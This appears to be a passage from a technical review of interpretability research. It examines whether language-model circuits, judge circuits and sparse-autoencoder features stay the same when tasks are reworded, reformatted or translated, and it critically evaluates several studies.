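In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The transfer test can therefore detect a complete change of mechanism. It might miss two partly overlapping mechanisms in an ordinary language model, and the team did not check whether interchanging states would have distinguished the two rules.

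### Edges the circuit does not contain

How strict a transfer test is depends on how it switches off the parts of the model outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the circuit's own edges. According to their review of the field, most studies keep all outgoing connections of any component that contributes an edge, so a head with one selected edge can send information along hundreds of others.

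The looser method raised the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B, from 12% to about 97%, and by 22 points in the smallest model. Under this method, a circuit may pass a transfer test because of edges it doesn't contain, and passing is then weak evidence that two circuits do the same work.

### A second task, and the limits of word frequency

The team repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after a subject and another noun, one singular and the other plural. Circuits again worked almost equally well across frequency bands, doing only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points better on their own band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered essentially all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples of one band, so there was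 little apparent specialisation to explain. The team did not repeat the interchange test on this task.

Every copying prompt has the same layout and follows the same rule, so changing how common the words are resembles filling a template with rarer names, not paraphrasing. The study shows that circuits with different edges can do the same work, but not whether they do so when the syntax or order of a question changes.

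### One hundred and thirty-six pairs of task variants

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* varies the prompts much more and finds that transfer often fails. The study covers IOI, addition, completing repeated sequences, and entity binding, in which a prompt lists objects in boxes and the model must name the object in one of them. For each task variant, the team used EAP-IG to find a circuit made up of the top 5% of edges. They counted a transfer as failed when the loss exceeded the variation expected from the choice of test prompts, typically about 6 percentage points.

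| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In its clearest case, the prompts list eight objects, as in "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H", and ask about either the first or the last. Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the last object has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, while its circuit for questions about the first object reaches only 0.27 on them. (The main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own questions, but the detailed results give 0.80.) The last-object circuit loses no faithfulness on questions about the first object. It scores 1.22 on them, which means it favors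 the correct answer more strongly than the full model does.

Overlap barely distinguished the pairs that transferred from those that failed. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that failed both ways. The split-half overlap was 0.58. Overlap tracked transfer more closely within a single series of variants. Both declined as the queried objects moved further apart in Qwen2.5-7B's list, with overlap falling from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and last.

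### Which variants are rewordings

Many of the variants change more than the wording.

| Task | Same question, reworded | Different names or labels | Harder or different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Order of the names in the first clause | "Person X" instead of a name | Third person; extra sentence; passive |
| Entity binding | Full stops instead of commas | Coloured boxes instead of lettered ones | More objects; different position queried |
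| Addition | Symbols or words; three verbal phrasings | None | Third number |
| Sequence completion | None | None | Longer pattern to match |

The passive IOI prompts swap the giver and the recipient, although the study presents them as a change of syntax that keeps everyone's role. In "John gave a drink to", John is the giver and the answer, "Mary", is the recipient. In "John was given a drink by", the answer is still "Mary", but she is now the giver.

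The clearest evidence about paraphrase comes from reworded addition questions. Llama-3.1-8B's circuits for questions such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?" overlapped by 0.51–0.56, close to the split-half figure, and had a faithfulness of 0.96–1.03 on one another's prompts. The circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for a verbal question overlapped by only 0.35, below the median for pairs that failed both ways. Yet the symbolic circuit had a faithfulness of 1.00 on the verbal question, and the verbal circuit had 0.90 on the symbolic one, compared with 0.93 for the symbolic circuit itself. The losses that count as failures in addition are therefore detectable, but at only a few points they are too small to suggest that the model adds in a different way.

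Other failures come from circuits that work poorly even on the prompts where they were found, which makes a loss on other prompts hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entity-binding circuit for lists with full stops scored 0.53 on lists with commas, where the comma circuit scored 1.10. But the full-stop circuit lost nothing by changing prompts, since it scored only 0.45 on its own. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for "Mary and John" scored 0.52 when the names were swapped, far below the 0.85 of the circuit found on those prompts, but it had scored only 0.59 on its own prompts.

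The seven pairs that failed in both directions all differ by more than a plain rewording. Three of them, one in each model, replace names with letters. One compares IOI prompts with a third person to prompts with an extra sentence, and the other three compare different positions in the list of boxes. Even in these seven pairs, the transferred circuit kept more than half of the model's preference in 13 of 14 tests.

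The results for list positions are still relevant to rewording. Moving "The fan is in box E" from the start of the list to the end leaves the question and its answer unchanged, but the question is now about the last object instead of the first. The drop from 0.93 to 0.27 therefore suggests that reordering facts can make a circuit inadequate, even though paraphrasing an addition question does not.

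The two studies disagree less than their main conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou's team mostly counted correct answers, while the other team measured how strongly the model preferred them. A circuit can still produce the correct answer when the preference for it is much weaker. If a loss of a few points counted as a failure to transfer, the transfer between rare and common words in Pythia-1.4B would probably also count as one-way.

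### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit that works on every prompt in a dataset may still combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this by merging two tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team found three circuits of the same size, one from addition prompts, one from entity-binding prompts and one from an equal mixture of the two.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
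|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit covers addition and entity binding, two tasks whose own circuits are nearly useless for each other. This is visible in its edges but not in its scores. Of the edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither. A circuit with 5% of this model's edges has about 50,000 of them, which leaves plenty of room for both tasks.

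The result held for all ten combinations of task pair and model tested with EAP-IG, and for seven of nine tested with plain EAP. In one exception, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so it had mostly dropped entity binding. Mixing doesn't always preserve both mechanisms, but faithfulness on a pooled set of paraphrases still can't show that the model processes them all the same way. To test that, researchers have to find a separate circuit for each phrasing and try it on the others.

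The team proposes grouping the prompts automatically before looking for circuits. Its program scores the edges for each prompt, keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and clusters prompts with similar sets. An existing method then finds one circuit per cluster.

Grouping prompts by the edges they use separated different tasks perfectly. It also kept the variants apart in all seven pairs that had failed both ways, but each cluster's circuit clearly worked on a different variant in only four of them. Random groups produced some division in two of the seven. For all the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The team also set the number of variants to look for within a task, which a researcher with unlabelled questions would not know. Because the groups are based on edges, two circuits with the same function can appear as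 separate mechanisms, so the groups still need a transfer test.

### Components that every task needs

Successful transfer does not by itself show that two circuits do the same work, because they may work on each other's prompts thanks to parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani therefore distinguish consistency from specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific if disabling it harms that task more than disabling other tasks' circuits does.

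By these definitions, the circuits of whole components described earlier were consistent but not specific. The neuron circuits were inconsistent but specific, since disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of 29.4 points more than disabling another task's. In Gemma-2-2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, which is unrelated to any particular task. Addition was the exception to the general pattern. Disabling the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

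Researchers therefore have to compare transfer between wordings with transfer to an unrelated task, as they must with overlap. In the mixing experiment, circuits for one task in Llama-3.1-8B had a faithfulness of between −0.17 and 0.55 on another. So a circuit that has a faithfulness of 0.5 on a paraphrase may share no more with the paraphrase's mechanism than a circuit for a different task would. The scores near 1 for reworded addition are well above this range.

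### When different structure means a different mechanism

Two circuits sharing few edges is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms, especially if repeated samples of the same wording also give different circuits. The evidence is much stronger if, with all edges outside the circuit switched off, each circuit works well on its own wording but does no better on the other than a circuit for an unrelated task. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B does something for the last object in a list that it doesn't do for the first. Its first-object circuit scores 0.27 on last-object questions. For comparison, circuits for two other tasks in that model scored −0.02 and 0.47 on entity binding. But the last-object circuit works on both kinds of question, so the model may use one mechanism with an additional part rather than two separate ones.

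If the circuit found for each phrasing works almost perfectly on the other, the model probably uses the same mechanism for both, but it could still use different ones. ACDC and EAP-IG, as these teams used them, keep or remove an edge at all word positions at once. If a model uses the same edge at the third word of one phrasing and the eighth word of another, a transferred circuit preserves both uses. This matters most for reordering, where the relevant words move. The same components can also carry different signals, as they do for different name orders in GPT-2 small.

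The template clusters in Wu and colleagues' study need the same tests. The agreement circuit that reversed the model's preference on another prompt failed to transfer, but that result covers only one pair of prompts in one direction. A fuller test would average the circuits within each cluster and run each averaged circuit on the other cluster's prompts. This would show whether GPT-2 small has two mechanisms for agreement or one mechanism for which the search returns two different circuits.

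## Circuits when the same judgement is asked for in another format

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. They may ask for a score from 1 to 5 or a yes or no. Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits for both to test whether the model makes the same judgement in both formats and only expresses it differently.

The team's opening example is a pair of sentences describing the boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5 in one format and answered "No" in the other. Both answers understate the similarity, because the team chose its similar pairs from those that human annotators had scored 4 or higher.

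Grades also depended on the format in larger comparisons. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) found that the yes-or-no verdicts of five older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, agreed poorly with the same models' scores on a 10-point scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six newer models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3.2, grade the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. After rescaling, the scores agreed closely for sentence similarity but much less for the quality of summaries and chatbot answers. Both studies let the models answer with some randomness, so some of the disagreement would appear even if a model used the same scale twice.

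### Edges between words

Edge attribution patching normally gives each edge one score, summed over the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. If an edge scores +100 at one word and −100 at another, the total is zero and the edge looks irrelevant. An edge that scores 3 at each of 50 words also outranks one that scores 100 at a single decisive word. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, preventing the first error replaced 17% of the edges in the top 1%, whereas rankings from different subsets of the data differed by only 4%.

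Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each edge separately at every word. It also scores the connections through which an attention head carries information from one word to another. Feldhus's team computes the score of such a connection, from word i to word j, as

A_ji · (V_i,clean − V_i,corrupted) · ∇Z_j

Here V_i is the information the head can pick up at word i, A_ji is the share of attention the head gives to word i when working at word j, and ∇Z_j is the rate at which the answer changes with the head's output at word j. The answer is the expected rating, Σ r · P(r). If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.4 to a rating of 5, the expected rating is 4.4.

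This formula keeps the attention shares fixed. Haklay and colleagues also score what happens when a head attends to different words. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by redirecting attention, so the formula could underrate similar heads in a grading circuit.

Researchers must align prompts of different lengths before averaging their scores. Haklay and colleagues label stretches of text by their role, such as "subject". Feldhus and colleagues count positions backwards from the end of the prompt, but ignore those positions when comparing two circuits, so an edge counts as shared even if the words it joins have moved.

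### A shared evaluator and separate formatters

The team studied Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the five tasks has a prompt that asks for a rating and another that asks for a word.

| Task | The rating prompt asks | The other prompt asks |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | How grammatically acceptable a sentence is | Whether it is acceptable |
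| Inference | How logically consistent a hypothesis is | What its relationship to the premise is |
| Similarity | How similar two sentences are in meaning | Whether they are similar |
| Helpfulness | How helpful and aligned a response is | Whether it is helpful and aligned |
| Reviews | How positive a review is | Whether it is positive |

The clean and corrupted prompts use the same template but contain different items, one deserving a high grade and the other a low one. The circuit therefore covers the components that respond to the item's quality. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 edges to their clean values recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating.

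For each task, the team traced one circuit per format. They call the part shared by both circuits the Latent Evaluator, and the parts specific to one circuit the Task Formatters. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, the two circuits contain 17 attention heads in total. Three are in both, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes-or-no circuit.

Any two overlapping circuits share a part, so overlap alone doesn't justify calling that part an "evaluator". Ratings collapsed when the team disabled enough of its edges. They also set its components to zero and tested the models' general knowledge. Accuracy usually fell, but in four of the five models it fell less than when they zeroed a random set of the same size, on all tests but one. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, compared with a fall to 20% for the random sets. Gemma-3-12B was the exception. Its score fell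 from 79% to 18%, compared with a fall to 56% for the random sets.

The random sets are a lenient comparison because they came from the whole network, including early layers that almost every task depends on, while the shared components lie mostly in the middle and late layers. Comparing against random components from the same layers would better test whether the evaluator specialises in judging.

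### Rewording the instruction

The team also kept the rating format and changed only the wording of the prompt, in two steps. They first reworded the instruction. For example, "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" became a request to rate its grammatical acceptability. They then also renamed the labels in front of the text, so that "Premise" and "Hypothesis" became "Statement A" and "Statement B".

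For Qwen2.5-7B on the inference task, the overlap among the top 200 edges after the first step was 74.9%, slightly above the split-half figure. Random sets overlapped by less than 5%. Renaming the labels as well lowered the overlap to 52.4%. The next table shows results for all six combinations the team tested, using the top 100 edges because detailed split-half results are available for them.

| Model and task | Split-half overlap | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
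|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. This is true on average, with means of 65% and 62% in the first two columns, but not for every task. For similarity, overlap after rewording was 16 to 18 points below the split-half figure in both models. If wording had no effect, the overlap should have been at least as high as that figure, and probably higher, because the reworded prompts contain the same items as the originals. The wording therefore probably affects the similarity circuits.

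The larger drop in the last column may not come from the labels alone, because the second step also rephrased the question. On the inference task, the model now had to say to what degree Statement B follows from Statement A, instead of how logically consistent the hypothesis was. A statement can be consistent with another without following from it. Changing the labels but not the question would isolate the labels' effect.

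### Moving a judgement between formats

The team tested whether the part shared by the two formats' circuits carries the judgement, which overlap alone can't show. They recorded the activity of the evaluator's components while the model gave a good item a high rating. They then ran the model on a yes-or-no prompt about a bad item and replaced the same components' activity with the recorded activity. If both formats use the same internal judgement, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes", or to "entailment" on the inference task. The table shows how often it did, in percent. An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs.

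| Model | Grammar | Inference | Similarity | Helpfulness | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100* | 99.1 | 100 | 100 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7* | 4.0 | 5.1 | 41.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0* | 4.2 | – | 22.2* | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 50.0 | 7.7* | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 96.8 | 5.3* | 1.1 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the injection changed at least 99% of the verdicts on inference, similarity and helpfulness. The model answered with a word and never with "5", so the yes-or-no prompt still set the form of the answer.

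This is good evidence that the two formats share information in Qwen2.5-7B, but the information need not be a finished judgement. The injection overwrites many components at once, and some of them may represent the text itself. In that case, the injection would replace the bad item with the good one, and the model would judge the good item in the usual way. Injecting only the latest shared components would help distinguish these possibilities.

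### Why the injection often fails

In the other four models, most injections fail. The team thinks the evaluator works but the formatter doesn't respond to its signal. On the inference task, the signal has to select one of three labels (entailment, neutral or contradiction). In Gemma-3-27B, the late components spread their support fairly evenly over these labels, and the most supported label gets 2.7 times as much as the least supported. On the similarity task, the ratio is 19, and the injection works on 96.8% of pairs.

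But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B had the same three labels and changed its verdict almost every time, while several models rarely changed theirs on tasks with only two answers. For example, Qwen2.5-14B changed just 5.1% of its similarity verdicts, and Gemma-3-27B changed 1.1% of its verdicts on reviews.

Feldhus and colleagues concede that the evaluator's activity could be specific to the format in these cases, but they give two reasons for attributing them to the formatter instead. First, they steered the model by averaging the difference in activity between good and bad items on one task and adding a multiple of that difference while the model graded another task. Adding the difference from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's mean rating on inference from 2.75 to 4.94. Second, the middle-to-late layers appear to represent judgements in similar ways in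 both formats. The team examined this with the logit lens, a technique that uses the model's own output step to convert intermediate activity into words. They describe this evidence as correlational.

The steering result only weakly supports their view because both tasks used ratings. When the team took the difference from yes-or-no prompts and added it to rating prompts, steering failed, even though both sets of prompts were about similarity. The mean rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5-7B, rose only from 3.04 to 3.47 in Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed in Gemma-3-27B. The signal therefore transferred between tasks but not between formats, as expected if it were format-specific.

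The team also ran the injection in reverse, from a confident "Yes" into a rating prompt. The expected rating rose for most pairs in about three quarters of the combinations, but the model's actual rating seldom changed to 4 or 5, except in two combinations, where it did so for 58% and 38% of pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the injection lowered the grammar ratings. The team had predicted that ratings would rarely change, because five numbers compete for the signal. But steering from another rating task pushed the expected rating close to 5 with the same five numbers available, so the competition can't always prevent a clear result. This comparison is only suggestive because the two interventions differ.

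For Qwen2.5-7B, there is strong evidence that a yes-or-no prompt can use the evaluator activity from a rating prompt. For the other models, most of the failures fit the idea that the chosen components don't control the verdict at least as well as they fit a selective formatter. Injecting activity from one yes-or-no prompt into another would help to decide between these explanations. If this changes Llama's verdicts, the formatter accepts a signal in its own format, and the problem lies in the activity from the rating prompt. If it doesn't, the chosen components probably don't control the verdict.

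### Reading the judgement directly

If a sound judgement exists inside the model and only the last step distorts it, reading the judgement from the activations should give better ratings. It did for similarity ratings in Llama-3.1-8B, where the model's stated ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human scores, its expected ratings 0.77, and a probe on its activations 0.89. In the other four models, the probe was at most 0.05 better than the expected rating. For reviews, the expected rating did better than the probe in all five models.

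Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a much larger gap when models compare two answers. They tested 50 models on a set where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels 46% of the time, while probes on the same models reached 85%. With the influence of length and other surface features removed, the probes still reached 69%.

The advantage disappeared on two sets where the models graded one answer at a time, which is closer to what Feldhus's team studied. Mukherjee and Sitaram also measured how early a change to the activations could alter the result. For comparisons this was typically 58% of the way through the layers, but for single grades it was 90–100%. A model grading a single answer may therefore not settle on a judgement until just before it responds. They point out that a successful probe or intervention doesn't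 prove that the model used the information when it reached its own verdict.

### Whether a new format asks the same question

All of this assumes that the two formats ask for the same judgement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, treat the available answers as part of the grading task. If the only options are "Yes" and "No", a grader who finds both reasonable has to pick one, and the reply doesn't show that the case was borderline. Two graders who hold the same view of a borderline text can therefore pick different answers. Adding "Maybe", or letting graders select every reasonable answer, records that the case was borderline.

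A rating of 3 and a "No" are consistent if the model says "No" to everything it rates at 3 or below. Testing for such a rule takes more than one item. Suppose a model rates three sentence pairs at 2, 3 and 4, and answers "No", "No" and "Yes" when asked a yes/no question about the same pairs. A cut-off between 3 and 4 explains all six replies. If it instead says "Yes" to the pair it rated at 3 and "No" to the pair it rated at 4, no cut-off explains the replies, and the two formats disagree. Counting such reversals would measure inconsistency without assuming what a 3 means.

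The inference task's two prompts ask for different judgements, so no cut-off can make them equivalent. "The man is a professional musician" is fully consistent with "A man is playing a guitar", so it could be rated 5, but it doesn't follow from that sentence, so the correct label is "neutral". The team left out neutral items, so the correct answers to the two prompts match, but activity that represents "fully consistent" still need not favour "entailment" over "neutral". This could explain some of the failed injections on inference even if the formatter works properly.

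A change of answer format therefore counts as a rewording only if a fixed rule converts answers in one format into answers in the other. The inference task, as worded here, does not meet this condition. The grammar, similarity, helpfulness and review tasks could meet it, with a cut-off that may differ between models.

### Five ways to ask for a count

Counting avoids this difficulty because the correct answer is the same number however the question is worded. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked for the count in five ways.

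| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Count the number of times "apple" appears | 14 |
| How many times does the word "apple" appear | 10 |
| The list first, then a short question | 8 |
| Tally the occurrences of "apple" | 10 |
| Count "apple" in the list | 8 |

To test whether the model's activations encoded the right number, Venkatesh trained probes on prompts with 3 to 15 copies of the word "apple". The probes predicted the count almost perfectly in the early and middle layers, and accounted for 93% of its variation in the last layer. But each extra "apple" makes the prompt longer, so the probes may have been detecting length instead of count. Testing lists of equal length with different numbers of apples would distinguish these explanations. Even if the probes detected only length, that is enough to work out the answer when a list contains nothing but apples, so the activations contained useful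 information that didn't lead to a correct reply.

With the first wording, the logit lens shows 10 as the leading number just before the MLP in layer 26, near the end of the network, and 14 just after it. This MLP contributes to the error but isn't the only cause. When Venkatesh replaced its output with its average output on lists of different words, the model answered 11 for both ten and eleven apples. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the MLP that appears to write the wrong number never produced the right one.

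The model gives the same correct answer for two of the five wordings. Just before layer 26, the leading number was 10 for "How many" and 8 for "Tally". The model seems to have reached the answer by different routes, although each wording was tested on only one list.

Putting commas between the apples in the original prompt also corrected the answer, but unlike the "How many" wording, it made the MLP favour 10 over 14. The MLP favoured 14 by 1.75 points with the original prompt and 10 by 4.13 points with commas. Under the "How many" wording, it still favoured 14 by 1.06 points, but the rest of the network outweighed it.

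## Learned features and attribution graphs across phrasings

Features are the units in the attribution graph for 36 + 59. They are meant to be more specific than attention heads, MLPs or single neurons, which often have several unrelated functions. If features are that specific, two wordings of a question should activate mostly the same ones.

### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns features by describing a model's activations as a sum of a few of them, drawn from a large dictionary. It computes an activation f_i for every feature and then uses these values to reconstruct the original numbers:

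f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

x ≈ Σ f_i d_i + c

Here x is the list of activations, e_i is the direction feature i responds to, d_i is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and b_i and c are constants. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping most features at zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has activations. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used up to 12,288 features to describe 768 activations in GPT-2 small, with at most 128 features active at once.

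A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Researchers can therefore trace a computation through the transcoder's features instead of the MLP's neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

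### Building a graph for one prompt

Features are an imperfect substitute for the MLPs. When Ameisen's team replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. To build an attribution graph, they correct for the difference on one prompt at a time:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record which features are active at each token and where each attention head attends.
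2. At each layer and token, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the MLP's real output. The difference becomes an error node in the graph.
3. They compute the edges. A feature's effect on a later feature is its activation times the weight between the two. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the edge is worth 2. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.
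4. They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

Before this last step, the error nodes make the output match the model's exactly, but they don't explain anything. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trace stops there. The graph also treats attention as fixed, so it shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to a particular word.

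Error nodes and attention patterns are specific to a prompt, so a reworded question has its own. Information carried by a feature in one graph may be part of an error node in the other. A comparison of features alone would then show the feature as missing, even though the model may still have used the same information.

### Five wordings per entity

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B using prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To test how stable the features are, they took 97 entities, such as cities and products, produced five wordings with the same answer for each entity, and built a graph for each wording. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap of the features.

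| Subject | All layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Authors of books | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Founders of companies | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| Painters | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

These figures are far above chance, which is close to zero for a dictionary of about 2.5 million features. But they don't isolate the effect of wording. The average for state capitals covers 1,225 comparisons, which is the number of pairs among 50 entities, and the counts for the other subjects also match the number of entity pairs. So the figures compare questions about different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland, rather than two wordings of the question about Dallas.

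The low overlap in the late layers is unsurprising because "Austin" and "Sacramento" need different output features. The graphs for two wordings of the Dallas question should overlap more. Measuring that overlap separately would show how much of the difference between graphs comes from wording.

In the same tests, individual features behaved very consistently. Their activation patterns had a stability score above 0.90 across wordings in every subject, and a feature was most active on the same token in 85–98% of cases. This is compatible with an overlap below 0.5, because overlap depends on which features are in each graph rather than how those features respond. Suppose two graphs have 300 features each and share 190. Their overlap is 190/410, or 0.46, even if all 190 shared features respond to the same words in both.

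A feature can also be active on both prompts but appear in only one graph. Birardi and Paulo keep only the most influential features, enough to account for 95% of the total influence on the answer. A feature that falls just below this cutoff for one wording is left out of that graph, although it may be as active as it is for the other wording.

Labels can make graphs look more different than they are. The graphs for Dallas and Oakland share 148 features, but the program gave 29 of them different names. Fifteen of those were called "Say (Austin)" in one graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. These features may help produce the name of a capital, and their label may just depend on the example.

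Features from one graph also affected the model's answers to other prompts. When Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, the model named the second state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features. They chose the best combination of features and the best strength for each pair; with one standard setting, the rate was 31.4%. The result shows that the features work with new cities, but all these prompts used the same template, so it doesn't show whether the features work with new wordings.

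### The same question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Translation changed nearly every word of the question, but the three attribution graphs share the same outline. In each, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, which then lead to a word in the right language.

The team identified 27 features in these graphs as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 had too little influence in at least one language to stay in that language's graph. This is direct evidence that graphs can differ more than the underlying feature activity. The team had picked the 27 features because they respond to many languages, so the 20 out of 27 is not an estimate for features in general.

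Some parts of the computation are specific to a language. One group of features detects the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark, and another produces the word in that language. The shared features for largeness often promote English words directly, whereas French and Chinese words depend more on language-specific output features.

Interventions support this division. The team suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. The shared features can therefore control the answer in all three languages, but only at about four times their normal strength. Replacing the language-detecting features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

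The researchers compared the features active anywhere in a paragraph with those active in its translation to see whether features are shared more widely. Features overlapped most in the middle layers, while those near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

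The features for opposites affect the answer partly by changing where attention heads attend. The graphs omit this important step because they treat attention patterns as fixed. Franco and colleagues found language-specific signals in attention in other models, so these graphs may make the three computations look more alike than they are.

### Features that recur across many prompts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for features that recur across prompts that share a concept but differ in meaning. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, and built attribution graphs that explain the probe's score instead of the next word. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The team describes these features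 as a stable core, with other features varying from prompt to prompt.

The way the features were chosen partly explains this result. A feature that is active on only a few prompts can hardly predict the score across all of them, so good predictors will usually be active on many. The random feature is also a weak baseline, since most features in a large dictionary are active on very few prompts.

A feature that recurs across prompts does not necessarily represent the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared on 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative ones, so it probably detects the type of text. For toxicity, two important features respond to insults and swear words. A paraphrase that expresses the same hostility politely might not activate them, so a core set of features that is stable across prompts could still change when a prompt is reworded.

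The core for a probe's score also explains little about the model's answer. When Palit and colleagues removed features that appeared only in the graph for the next word, that word changed in 92–100% of cases, but the probe's score hardly changed.

### Six changes to one sentence

Other studies compare the active features directly, without building a graph. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) made six kinds of change to 1,000 prompts and tested them with 27 autoencoders for eight models. Every version of a prompt keeps one phrase intact, and they compared the features active at the last token of that phrase. The examples in the table are changes to "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater."

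| Change | Example | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | Adds a sentence about an office window | 0.38 |
| Distracting context | Adds a note about bicycles, to be ignored | 0.36 |
| Instruction around the text | Adds "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 |
| Format | Adds "Prompt:" | 0.38 |
| Punctuation | Adds a comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
| Word replacement | Changes "Maya" to "Olivia" | 0.78 |

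Adding context or a wrapper replaced about half of the active features, while small edits replaced less than a fifth. The share of features replaced doesn't reflect how much the meaning changed, since adding "Prompt:" barely changes the meaning, while replacing Maya with Olivia makes the sentence about someone else. The figure for small edits may also understate their effect, because these models process text from left to right and an edit after the measured phrase cannot change the phrase's features.

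The changes were systematic. For each prompt and kind of change, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features with large shifts in a consistent direction. On new versions of the same change, these features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features drawn at random from the same pool of strongly changing candidates.

A few such features can affect a classifier that uses them. The researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The six changes altered 4.2–9.5% of the classifiers' decisions. Restoring about 20 features to their original values inside the classifier corrected roughly 72% of the resulting errors.

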